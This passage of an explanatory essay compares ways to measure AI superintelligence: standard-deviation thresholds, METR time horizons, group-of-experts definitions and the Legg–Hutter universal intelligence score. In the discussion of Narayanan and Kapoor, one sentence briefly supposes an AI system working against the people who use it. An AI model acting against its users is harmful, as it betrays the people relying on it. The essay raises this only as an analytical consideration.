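The median is at zero, so *s*(AI) has to be three times *s*(top).

Suppose the top researcher is one in 1,000. That is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, and the threshold for the AI is three times that, or 9.27. On an IQ scale, that would be a score of only 239, but on a normal curve only about one draw in 10²⁰ is that high. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever been born. Even if all of them had been researchers of this kind, we would need about a billion times as many to expect one who reached the threshold. The rarity increases so quickly because the height of the normal curve at *s* standard deviations from the median is proportional to e^(−*s*²/2), so tripling *s* multiplies the exponent by nine.

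If the top researcher is one in 100, the lead over the median is 2.33 standard deviations and the threshold is 6.98, or about one in 670 billion. 670 billion is around seven times the number of people ever born, so this level is still extremely rare, but it is more than a hundred million times as common as one in 10²⁰. If we treat the best of *n* researchers as one in *n*, the threshold depends heavily on the size of the staff.

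| Researchers at the company | Top researcher (standard deviations) | Threshold for the AI | Rarity at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 3.84 | one in 17,000 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 6.98 | one in 670 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 9.27 | one in 10²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 11.16 | one in 3 × 10²⁸ |

A company could therefore raise the threshold for superintelligence by hiring more people of the same quality. With a staff of ten, the threshold is so low that a few people in a large profession would probably exceed it.

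The project's definition of artificial superintelligence requires the same doubled gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. Professions differ in size and in how competent their members are, so the requirement would vary from task to task. The project therefore replaces the actual median professional with the hypothetical median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, if they had all trained professionally for the task. If the best human is one in a million in that population, the threshold is 14.26 standard deviations above the median, or about one in 5 × 10⁴⁵.

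### What the normal curve adds

Percentiles depend only on order, so the project's method gives "twice the gap" a definite meaning even when capability can only be ranked. The distances come from the normal curve, so a different curve would give different distances.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers an alternative scale that counts factors of ten in rank. An AI six factors of ten above the best human would be the best in a population a million times larger. On this scale, a one-in-1,000 researcher is 500 times as rare as the median researcher, who is one in two. If we apply the project's rule, the threshold for superintelligence is twice that gap above the one-in-1,000 researcher. That adds two more factors of 500, which makes the threshold one in 1,000 × 500 × 500, or one in 250 million. If everyone alive were a researcher of this kind, about thirty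 people would qualify. The same rule gives a threshold of one in 10²⁰ on the standard-deviation scale.

Redwood Research prefers standard deviations because, it argues, rank ordering "isn't sufficiently aggressive" near the top of the human range and beyond. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million adds 1.66 standard deviations, but going from one in 10¹² to one in 10¹⁵ adds only 0.91. An AI that gained standard deviations at a steady rate would therefore have to climb through the ranks faster and faster. Data on human ranks cannot show whether AI ability will grow this way.

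Real populations also depart from the normal curve far from the middle. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 cm tall, nearly 14 standard deviations above the average in the giraffe example. Under a normal curve, fewer than one man in 10⁴⁰ would be that tall. Wadlow had an overactive pituitary gland, which can produce heights that the ordinary mixture of genes and diet cannot. If some rare condition raised research taste in a similar way, extraordinary researchers would be more common than the curve implies.

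Biology could also limit how far human ability extends. Skull size, energy supply and the speed of nerve cells constrain human brains, presumably on every parallel Earth. If there is a best possible human researcher, the higher standard deviations all correspond to abilities just below that person's, with each step much rarer but hardly more capable. An AI would then pass 9.27 standard deviations by roughly matching the best possible human. Any better system would be at the 100th percentile, which the inverse normal function converts to infinity, so all such systems would tie, as they do at Level 5.

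Chess may already have reached this point. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the project's earlier model, argues that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would never match the top chess programs, even after studying for billions of years. If that is true of every player any parallel Earth could produce, the top programs are all infinitely many standard deviations above us.

### What remains without the parallel Earths

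Finding the percentile of an AI that surpasses every human requires a measure of capability and knowledge of how that capability would vary among people who don't exist. No existing table of percentiles extends to one in 10²⁰. The December model assumes that research taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. In the model, a one-in-1,000 researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste and gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments.

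This assumption makes the imaginary people unnecessary. The model could use the lognormal curve to turn taste into a percentile and then the inverse normal function to turn the percentile into standard deviations, but the two steps cancel out. What remains is a rule about multiplication. The threshold is 3.7³, or about 51 times the median researcher's taste and 14 times the top researcher's. (The model also includes an upper limit on taste, which lowers these figures somewhat.)

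Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier definition used such a rule directly, measuring skill by the value of a researcher's labour and counting gaps in doublings. To estimate the gap, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from better choice of experiments alone. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so the AI would be about ten times as good as the top researcher at choosing experiments. Because the value of labour has a true zero, this ratio is meaningful in a way that an IQ of 6,455 is not. But it rests on eight people's guesses about their colleagues, which are weak evidence.

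A little evidence also suggests that each standard deviation is worth the same factor within the human range. In a 12-response survey that the project used, the gain per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The answers do not extend to 9.27 standard deviations. For that region, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that returns to skill do not diminish sharply among the best researchers and that nothing suggests humans are near the limits of intelligence. They expect an AI at those limits would be at least a thousand times better than top humans at selecting experiments. Their reasons make it plausible that research taste can go far beyond the best human's, but they do not show that each of the next six standard deviations is worth as much as each of the first three.

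### Why forecasters use the human range as a unit

The project's reasons for measuring in human ranges are mostly practical. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains that people at AI companies have at least some intuition about how much better their best researchers are than their median ones, so forecasters can survey them. Forecasters also need to know how quickly AI will move through that range, and they can estimate this from other domains in which it has already done so. Chess and translation have no common unit of skill, but each has a median practitioner and a best one. Lifland acknowledges a lot of uncertainty in both estimates. The AI Futures Project likewise warns that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses and that it calculates the milestones for general capabilities very roughly. (For its earlier coding milestone, the model extrapolates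 the length of the tasks that AI can complete.)

In the model, the doubled gap in effect measures how much further training has to go. Effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by gains in software efficiency, determines how good the AI's research taste is. If effective compute has to grow a hundredfold to take AI from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's, it has to grow another ten-thousandfold to reach the superintelligent researcher's, provided that each standard deviation still requires the same proportional increase.

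The label is therefore more specific than "better than any human", because it specifies the people in the comparison, the skill and the size of the extrapolation. It also concerns the quality of research judgement more than the quantity of work, since the definition limits the AI to 1 percent of the company's computing power. A company could test the claim within the human range by mixing the AI's proposed experiments with those of its staff and seeing which proved most valuable. Once the AI's proposals were consistently the best, the company could still measure how much they sped up research, but no researcher's results would show what 9.27 standard deviations should look like.

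## Measuring ability in people and hours

A scale based on hours of work has a true zero and doesn't stop at the level of the best human, so it avoids some faults of IQ scores and percentiles. Several researchers therefore express an AI system's ability as the amount of human work it can match, from one professional's afternoon to a decade's work by a whole scientific field.

### How METR computes a time horizon

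The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them on tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

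METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for tasks of each length. We can write it as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls off. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

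The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

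The hours are how long a task would take a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. A regular employee might need far fewer. The work also has to be connected. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, counts as a long task.

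### Twenty-seven hours of what?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. The paper found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about 6.4 months.

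This progress has made measurement harder. Finding where a curve crosses 50 percent requires tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR marked every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it then had. Longer tasks help, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work. Cotra notes that METR already relied more on guessed human times for its long tasks than for its short ones.

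Errors in the human times carry over to the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the new tasks, the true value behind an estimate of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

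Even if tasks were timed perfectly, an AI with a 27-hour horizon wouldn't necessarily be 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, and the doublings in between may not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to work out how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with each doubling of that time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons can rank AIs by capability, but they give little information about the size of the gaps between them.

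The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. METR's main results come from tasks that a computer can mark, but the November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no answer key, so skilled people have to spend time judging whether a model has succeeded.

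Horizons on ordinary work can be much shorter too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That puts the horizon at about three hours or less, compared with METR's 27. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. That is a fair criticism of anyone who applies the 27-hour figure to research in general, but a weaker criticism of the measurement itself. OpenAI's estimates are for work inside the company, where people know the code and its history, and a task that takes an insider three hours could take METR's newcomer a day or more.

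### When the horizon is infinite

A system that completed 90 percent of tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon, because its curve would never fall to 50 percent. The same would be true of a system that completed 99 percent, so the scale would not separate the two. Level 5 in Google DeepMind's scheme likewise does not separate a superhuman chess program from a better one.

The AI Futures Project describes another way a system's horizon could be infinite. It suggests that a horizon most naturally means the task length beyond which it would be better to hire a person. By that definition, a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon even if it usually fails at the longest ones, because people usually fail at those too. The same system could have a finite horizon by METR's method, which measures whether the AI succeeds, not whether a person would have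 done better.

This matters for forecasts, because an exponential trend eventually passes every finite length but never reaches infinity. If engineers will one day build a system that beats people at every length, then on the natural reading the trend has to bend upwards and become infinite at some date. The project's forecasters therefore prefer a curve that grows faster than an exponential. When one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, substituted a plain exponential, the forecast date for fully automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. So part of that forecast depends on how the unit behaves at the top of its range, where nobody has data.

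### From one person to a research field

A scale based on hours also has a practical limit, because few tasks take one person longer than a career. The AI researcher Richard Ngo extends the scale by adding people. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI has to beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as founding a startup or supervising a large project. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

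Measuring ability with two numbers, people and hours, makes some systems impossible to rank against each other. One system might beat any single person who has a year but lose to a thousand people who have a day, while another does the reverse. The first could be better at writing a novel and the second at searching a million documents. Multiplying people by days would rank the thousand people above the one person, but it assumes that people and days are interchangeable. Very large groups are also hard to use as a measure, because nobody has seen eight billion people work on one problem or knows how well they would do.

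A reader also objected to the time limit. The physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has thought about the subject for decades. If those decades don't count towards the limit, a one-second AGI has to match a lifetime's expertise. Ngo thought such questions too specialised to matter much, and few people could ask them. But the same problem arises, on a smaller scale, with any engineer who has spent two months getting to know a new machine. METR avoids the problem by using newcomers, but this leaves out what experienced staff know.

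*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a smaller group and describes it in more detail. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. The paper borrows the idea of a continuum of intelligence from the Legg–Hutter score, a mathematical measure, but sets the threshold for ASI in terms of people. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

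If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 50,000, the human side puts in 200,000 to 500,000 person-years, which is 400 million to a billion hours at 2,000 hours a year. The system has about one year to do better. Extending METR's trend to these totals would mix two different quantities, because METR's hours are the connected work of one person, while most of the hours in a research field are parallel. Ten people working for 20,000 years would not produce what 20,000 people produce in ten, although both groups supply 200,000 person-years. Ignoring this difference, a 27-hour horizon would have to double 24 or 25 times, which at 3.6 months a doubling takes a little over seven years.

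Genewein and colleagues assume that the group coordinates well and achieves the best that people hypothetically could, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size, so adding people never makes the group worse. This standard is clear, though no real field meets it. A system could also fail the speed condition for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designers are.

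### Why the people need a date

Human ability grows with tools. If the comparison set no cutoff date for the technology people can use, they could match any ASI by building one themselves and giving it the problem, so no system could ever qualify as an ASI. Genewein and colleagues think tens of thousands of people could not build one in ten years starting from 2010 technology.

The choice of year affects whether a system meets the standard. The technology of 2010 already included chess programs that beat every human player, so an AI would have to outperform those programs and any improvements a large team could make to them in a decade. If the date were 1950, Deep Blue would meet the standard for chess more easily. The date also makes the standard hard to apply, because no one can assemble the group. The nearest substitute would be to give an AI what a field knew in 2010 and compare its results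 after a year with what the field had found by 2020. The test's designers would have to keep the later discoveries out of the AI's training data, and the real field was far less well coordinated than the imaginary group.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with people who have all their tools, including AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that modern humans differ from ancient ones much more in knowledge and tools than in biology, and would count as superintelligent beside their distant ancestors. They care mainly about power, and they deny that AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help.

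People who have an AI do at least as well as the AI alone unless they make its answers worse, because they can always hand in those answers unchanged. This is true whether the AI is a pocket calculator or a superintelligence, so it is more informative to measure how much the people add. Suppose that an AI alone solves 70 of 100 problems, people with 2010 tools solve 40, and people with the AI solve 85. A year later, a new AI solves 95 alone, and people who use it also solve 95. The AI doesn't beat the people who use it in either year, but they add 15 problems in the first year and none in the second.

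Genewein and colleagues considered making that second case the definition of superintelligence. On this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet than their own definition, since people may still contribute something to a strong AI's work long after the AI outperforms every group without one. They also found the name misleading, because even a system that needs no help with its thinking needs people to use it for results they find worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore compatible with the rejected definition, since an AI could make human thinking redundant and still not be more intelligent than people who use it.

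Narayanan and Kapoor recognise cases in which people add almost nothing. In chess, they write, a human paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed and expect such cases to be rare, because most real tasks don't depend on rapid calculation. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, especially people in teams with simple automated tools. This prediction is testable, and the tools it refers to are much weaker than the AI.

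In their comparison, they also assume that the AI helps. If a system were working against people, their ability to compete with it would depend on what other tools they had. The right reference point would then be people with the best AI they could still rely on.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a mind to be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Measuring a system's ability as an amount of human work does not show which kind of superintelligence it has. If 20,000 copies of an expert-level AI each ran ten times as fast as a person, coordinated perfectly and never had to wait for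 an experiment, they would do in a year what DeepMind's imaginary group does in ten, though no copy would be smarter than an expert.

More computing power most directly lets AIs run faster and in greater numbers. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can speed up an AI's processing, copy it together with everything it remembers, and pool what the copies learn. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

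Quality matters for the comparison only if it achieves something that speed and numbers cannot. The physicist David Deutsch denies that it ever does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He thinks people have crossed a threshold in explanation similar to one in computing. A simple calculator cannot run a chess program at any speed, but a universal computer can run every program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A superintelligence might think faster and hold more in mind, but in Deutsch's view people can make up both deficits with computers.

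The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known example suggesting that speed cannot always replace quality of thought. In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it would not. Someone who thinks humans compare to a superintelligence as dogs compare to humans will expect that speeding up human minds would not be enough to match it.

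Deutsch can accept everything about the dog, which on this view lies below the threshold. The disagreement is over whether there is another threshold above us, and the dog is no evidence about that. But universality guarantees less than it seems to. A computer that tries every string of symbols in order of length will find a proof of any theorem that has one. If the shortest proof has 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, the search may have to go through 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. A machine that had checked 10³⁰ strings every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10⁴⁸. A mathematician who finds the proof in a month has a quality that the machine lacks, even if the difference is technically one of speed. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand whatever a superintelligence discovers, it might take them longer than the universe has existed to discover it themselves.

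METR has tried to test on real work whether extra quantity makes up for lower quality. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each one-percent gain in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

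METR had also found in earlier tests that AI was cheaper than people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones. Past the point where the curves cross, more spending on AI achieved less than the same spending on people. There may be no number of copies of GPT-5 that equals one good volunteer on this task, just as no number of copies of Vinge's dog would. Newer models could do much better, and METR considers the human figure very uncertain. The method could also detect an AI of higher quality than people, if people's returns flattened while the AI's kept rising. An AI that was cheaper than people at every budget would again have an infinite horizon, but the shapes of the two curves would still be informative.

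### Problems that people had left open

AI systems have solved problems that people had worked on for generations, which looks like direct evidence of ability beyond any human group. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

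The problem was open for 80 years, but nobody recorded how many hours mathematicians spent on it. The total could be a few person-years or several hundred. People who believe a conjecture spend their time trying to prove it, so the effort that went into looking for a counterexample may have been small even if the total was large. Two of the NanoGPT contest's most active contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. The published record of an old problem leaves out failed attempts like these.

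METR's usual method can't estimate how long a person would take on a problem nobody had solved, because it averages the times of people who succeeded. The hours people spent without success give only a lower limit. A time horizon also needs a success rate. If a company tries its model on a thousand open problems and announces the ten that it solves, those ten don't show that the model can solve half of all problems of that difficulty.

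The result does rank the model above the mathematicians who tried this one task, since it succeeded where all of them had failed. That is stronger evidence than a perfect score on an examination, where the examiners know the answers. But the comparison covers only the people who tried, with the time they had. It doesn't show whether 20,000 coordinated experts could have done the same in ten years. It also doesn't show whether the model succeeded through the quality of its ideas or through speed and numbers. The model might have had an idea that no one would have reached, or it might have explored thousands of ordinary ideas that no one had the patience to follow.

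Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*. The achievement belongs to a person with AI, which again raises the question of the reference point. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At five seconds a line, a full-time reader would need about 12 years for the first version and under three weeks for the second. One of Deutsch's universal explainers could read either, but few people would spend a third of a career reading one proof.

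## Mathematical measures of intelligence that do not mention humans

Measuring a time horizon requires timing people, and an IQ score ranks someone within a population. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without referring to people, so that one scale could cover a fly, a person and a superintelligence. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They rejected IQ-style scores for machines because some machines could perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and because each new generation of machines would change the population. They wanted an absolute measure, and began with a definition in words: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

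### Reward in every computable environment

In their framework, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action, and the response includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round, the agent guesses how many will land heads, sees the result and earns a reward if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

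An agent's score is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including those with an element of chance. The total reward in each can't exceed 1.
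- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the Legg–Hutter score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

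Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would never add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. An agent that answers 58 would be right in some environments, but those count for less because they have longer programs.

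A simple environment can still be hard. The rules of Go fit into a short program, but the game is difficult to play well. An extremely intricate environment can also be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter worked out how a few simple agents would compare. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and it improves if it also remembers the previous step or plans one step further ahead. This order matches most people's intuitions about general ability. But Legg and Hutter didn't know where a person would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

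Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that "more intelligent" should mean the same when we compare two AI systems as when we compare two people, since otherwise we are using one word for two concepts. No person has a Legg–Hutter score, so nobody can check whether the measure would put a gifted mathematician above an average one. This leaves a doubt about whether the score measures what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

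### The agent at the top

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. The score uses the same weights, so no other agent can do better on average. AIXI is at the top by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. It can still do worse than a specialized agent in a particular environment. For example, a chess program is built to play chess, whereas AIXI would have to find out that it was playing chess.

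No computer can run AIXI. Finding the complexity of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, including some that are still running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. But ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a program could store AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in an enormous table, with *k* so large that later rewards hardly matter. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent, since they care only about what an agent achieves.

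The scale limits how many times more intelligent one agent can be than another. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some computable environments give every agent the full reward and others give every agent nothing. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one natural choice of weights gives a random agent a score of exactly 1/2. With those weights, no agent, not even AIXI, can score twice as high as a random one, so nothing could be 10,000 times as intelligent as a person who does at least as well as chance. If we subtracted 1/2 from every score to put the random agent at zero, a machine that had scored 0.6 would score 10,000 times as high as a person who had scored 0.50001, but only because we moved the zero.

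Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, describe their use of the score as "not literal". They borrow from it a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, and argue that with this continuum they don't need to say exactly which score marks the start of superintelligence. Because AIXI begins with no experience and learns as it goes, they say it should be compared with the whole procedure for training a language model. To compare a finished model with AIXI, we would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

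This is rather weak support for claims about superintelligence. The theory guarantees that AIXI scores at least as high as any person, but a person's score could be half of AIXI's or 99 percent of it, which would leave very different amounts of room for superintelligence. Equal steps in score also needn't take equal effort. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need computing power that grows very rapidly to improve their scores at a steady rate.

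Measuring even one system's score would be difficult. Legg and Hutter suggested testing a system in environments defined by randomly generated programs and weighting the results by program length. But in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that calculations can approach the true value but never determine it with certainty, and that building a practical test is not straightforward.

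### How the reference machine changes the order

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. An environment that takes one instruction to program on one machine may take a page of code on another. For example, three environments could have programs that are one, two and three bits long on machine U but three, two and one bits long on machine V.

| Environment | Weight on U | Weight on V | Agent P's reward | Agent Q's reward |
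|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On machine U, agent P scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and agent Q scores 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4375, so P is more intelligent. On machine V, Q leads by 0.70 to 0.2625, although neither agent has changed. P is ahead only when the first environment outweighs the other two together, so making that environment's program one bit longer on machine U would put Q ahead, by 0.3875 to 0.30.

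The Legg–Hutter score can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine, which computer scientists often treat as harmless. A universal machine can run every program, and it can imitate any other universal machine using an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length. Program lengths on two machines therefore differ by no more than the length of an interpreter. A thousand extra bits make almost no difference when compressing a large file. In the Legg–Hutter score, however, environments with short programs get most of the weight, and a thousand extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

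Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can put AIXI near the bottom of the scale. An AIXI built for an ordinary machine chooses some first action. Another machine can give 99.9 percent of the weight to a single environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Measured on this second machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

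The same method can give a high score to any agent that a computer can run. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, the policy scores as close to the maximum as we like, even if the policy is to do nothing. An AIXI built for that machine would also do nothing, to avoid the penalty, unless it expected almost no reward from doing nothing. The machine does not have to differ much from an ordinary one. For AIXI to depart from the policy only when it expects less than 1/1024 of the maximum reward from following it, the machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

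Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, so dominance doesn't provide a ranking that is independent of the weights either. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does at a certain moment and punishes anything else. So if two agents ever behave differently while reward is at stake, the first ranks higher under one reference machine and the second ranks higher under another. If every machine were admissible, no such comparison would be determinately true by D'Ambrosio and Hedden's test for "smarter".

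### Natural machines and human interests

Leike and Hutter deliberately chose reference machines that create problems for the measure, and they call these machines unnatural. Nobody would design a computer with a special short program for an environment that punishes an agent for doing anything. Reasonable machines may all give largely similar rankings. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make only a minor difference for highly intelligent systems. That is plausible when two systems are far apart in ability, such as Deep Blue and a system that can learn most games. There is less reason to expect similar rankings when the systems are close or excel at different things.

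Nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by imagining machines that imitate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely. If the process converged, the machines imitated most often could be considered the simplest, but Müller proved that it never does. Another option is to accept only machines that can run a standard machine's programs through a short interpreter, and vice versa, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

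Anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could instead limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest", as Genewein and colleagues suggest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI the best possible agent. A softer version keeps every task but gives more weight to the ones people care about, for instance by choosing a reference machine on which those tasks have short programs.

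This brings people back into the measure, because human interests would decide which tasks count. Human performance need not set the standard, as it does in an IQ score. People want better batteries, for example, and an engineer can measure a battery in watt-hours per kilogram without knowing what the best human chemist has achieved. An AI could therefore surpass every human result and still be measured on the same scale. The measure would no longer suit all possible minds equally, since intelligent dolphins would presumably choose other tasks, but that seems a small loss if we want to know what AI will mean for us.

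The word "future" causes more trouble, because nobody can list what people will care about in fifty years, and capable AI systems may influence it. Suppose a company's system is very good at inventing a new kind of puzzle, and the company's advertising persuades a billion people to take up the hobby. The system's score would rise even if it had learned nothing new. A list fixed today would avoid this but leave out problems that only become interesting once someone or something discovers them.

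### Is a simple world more likely?

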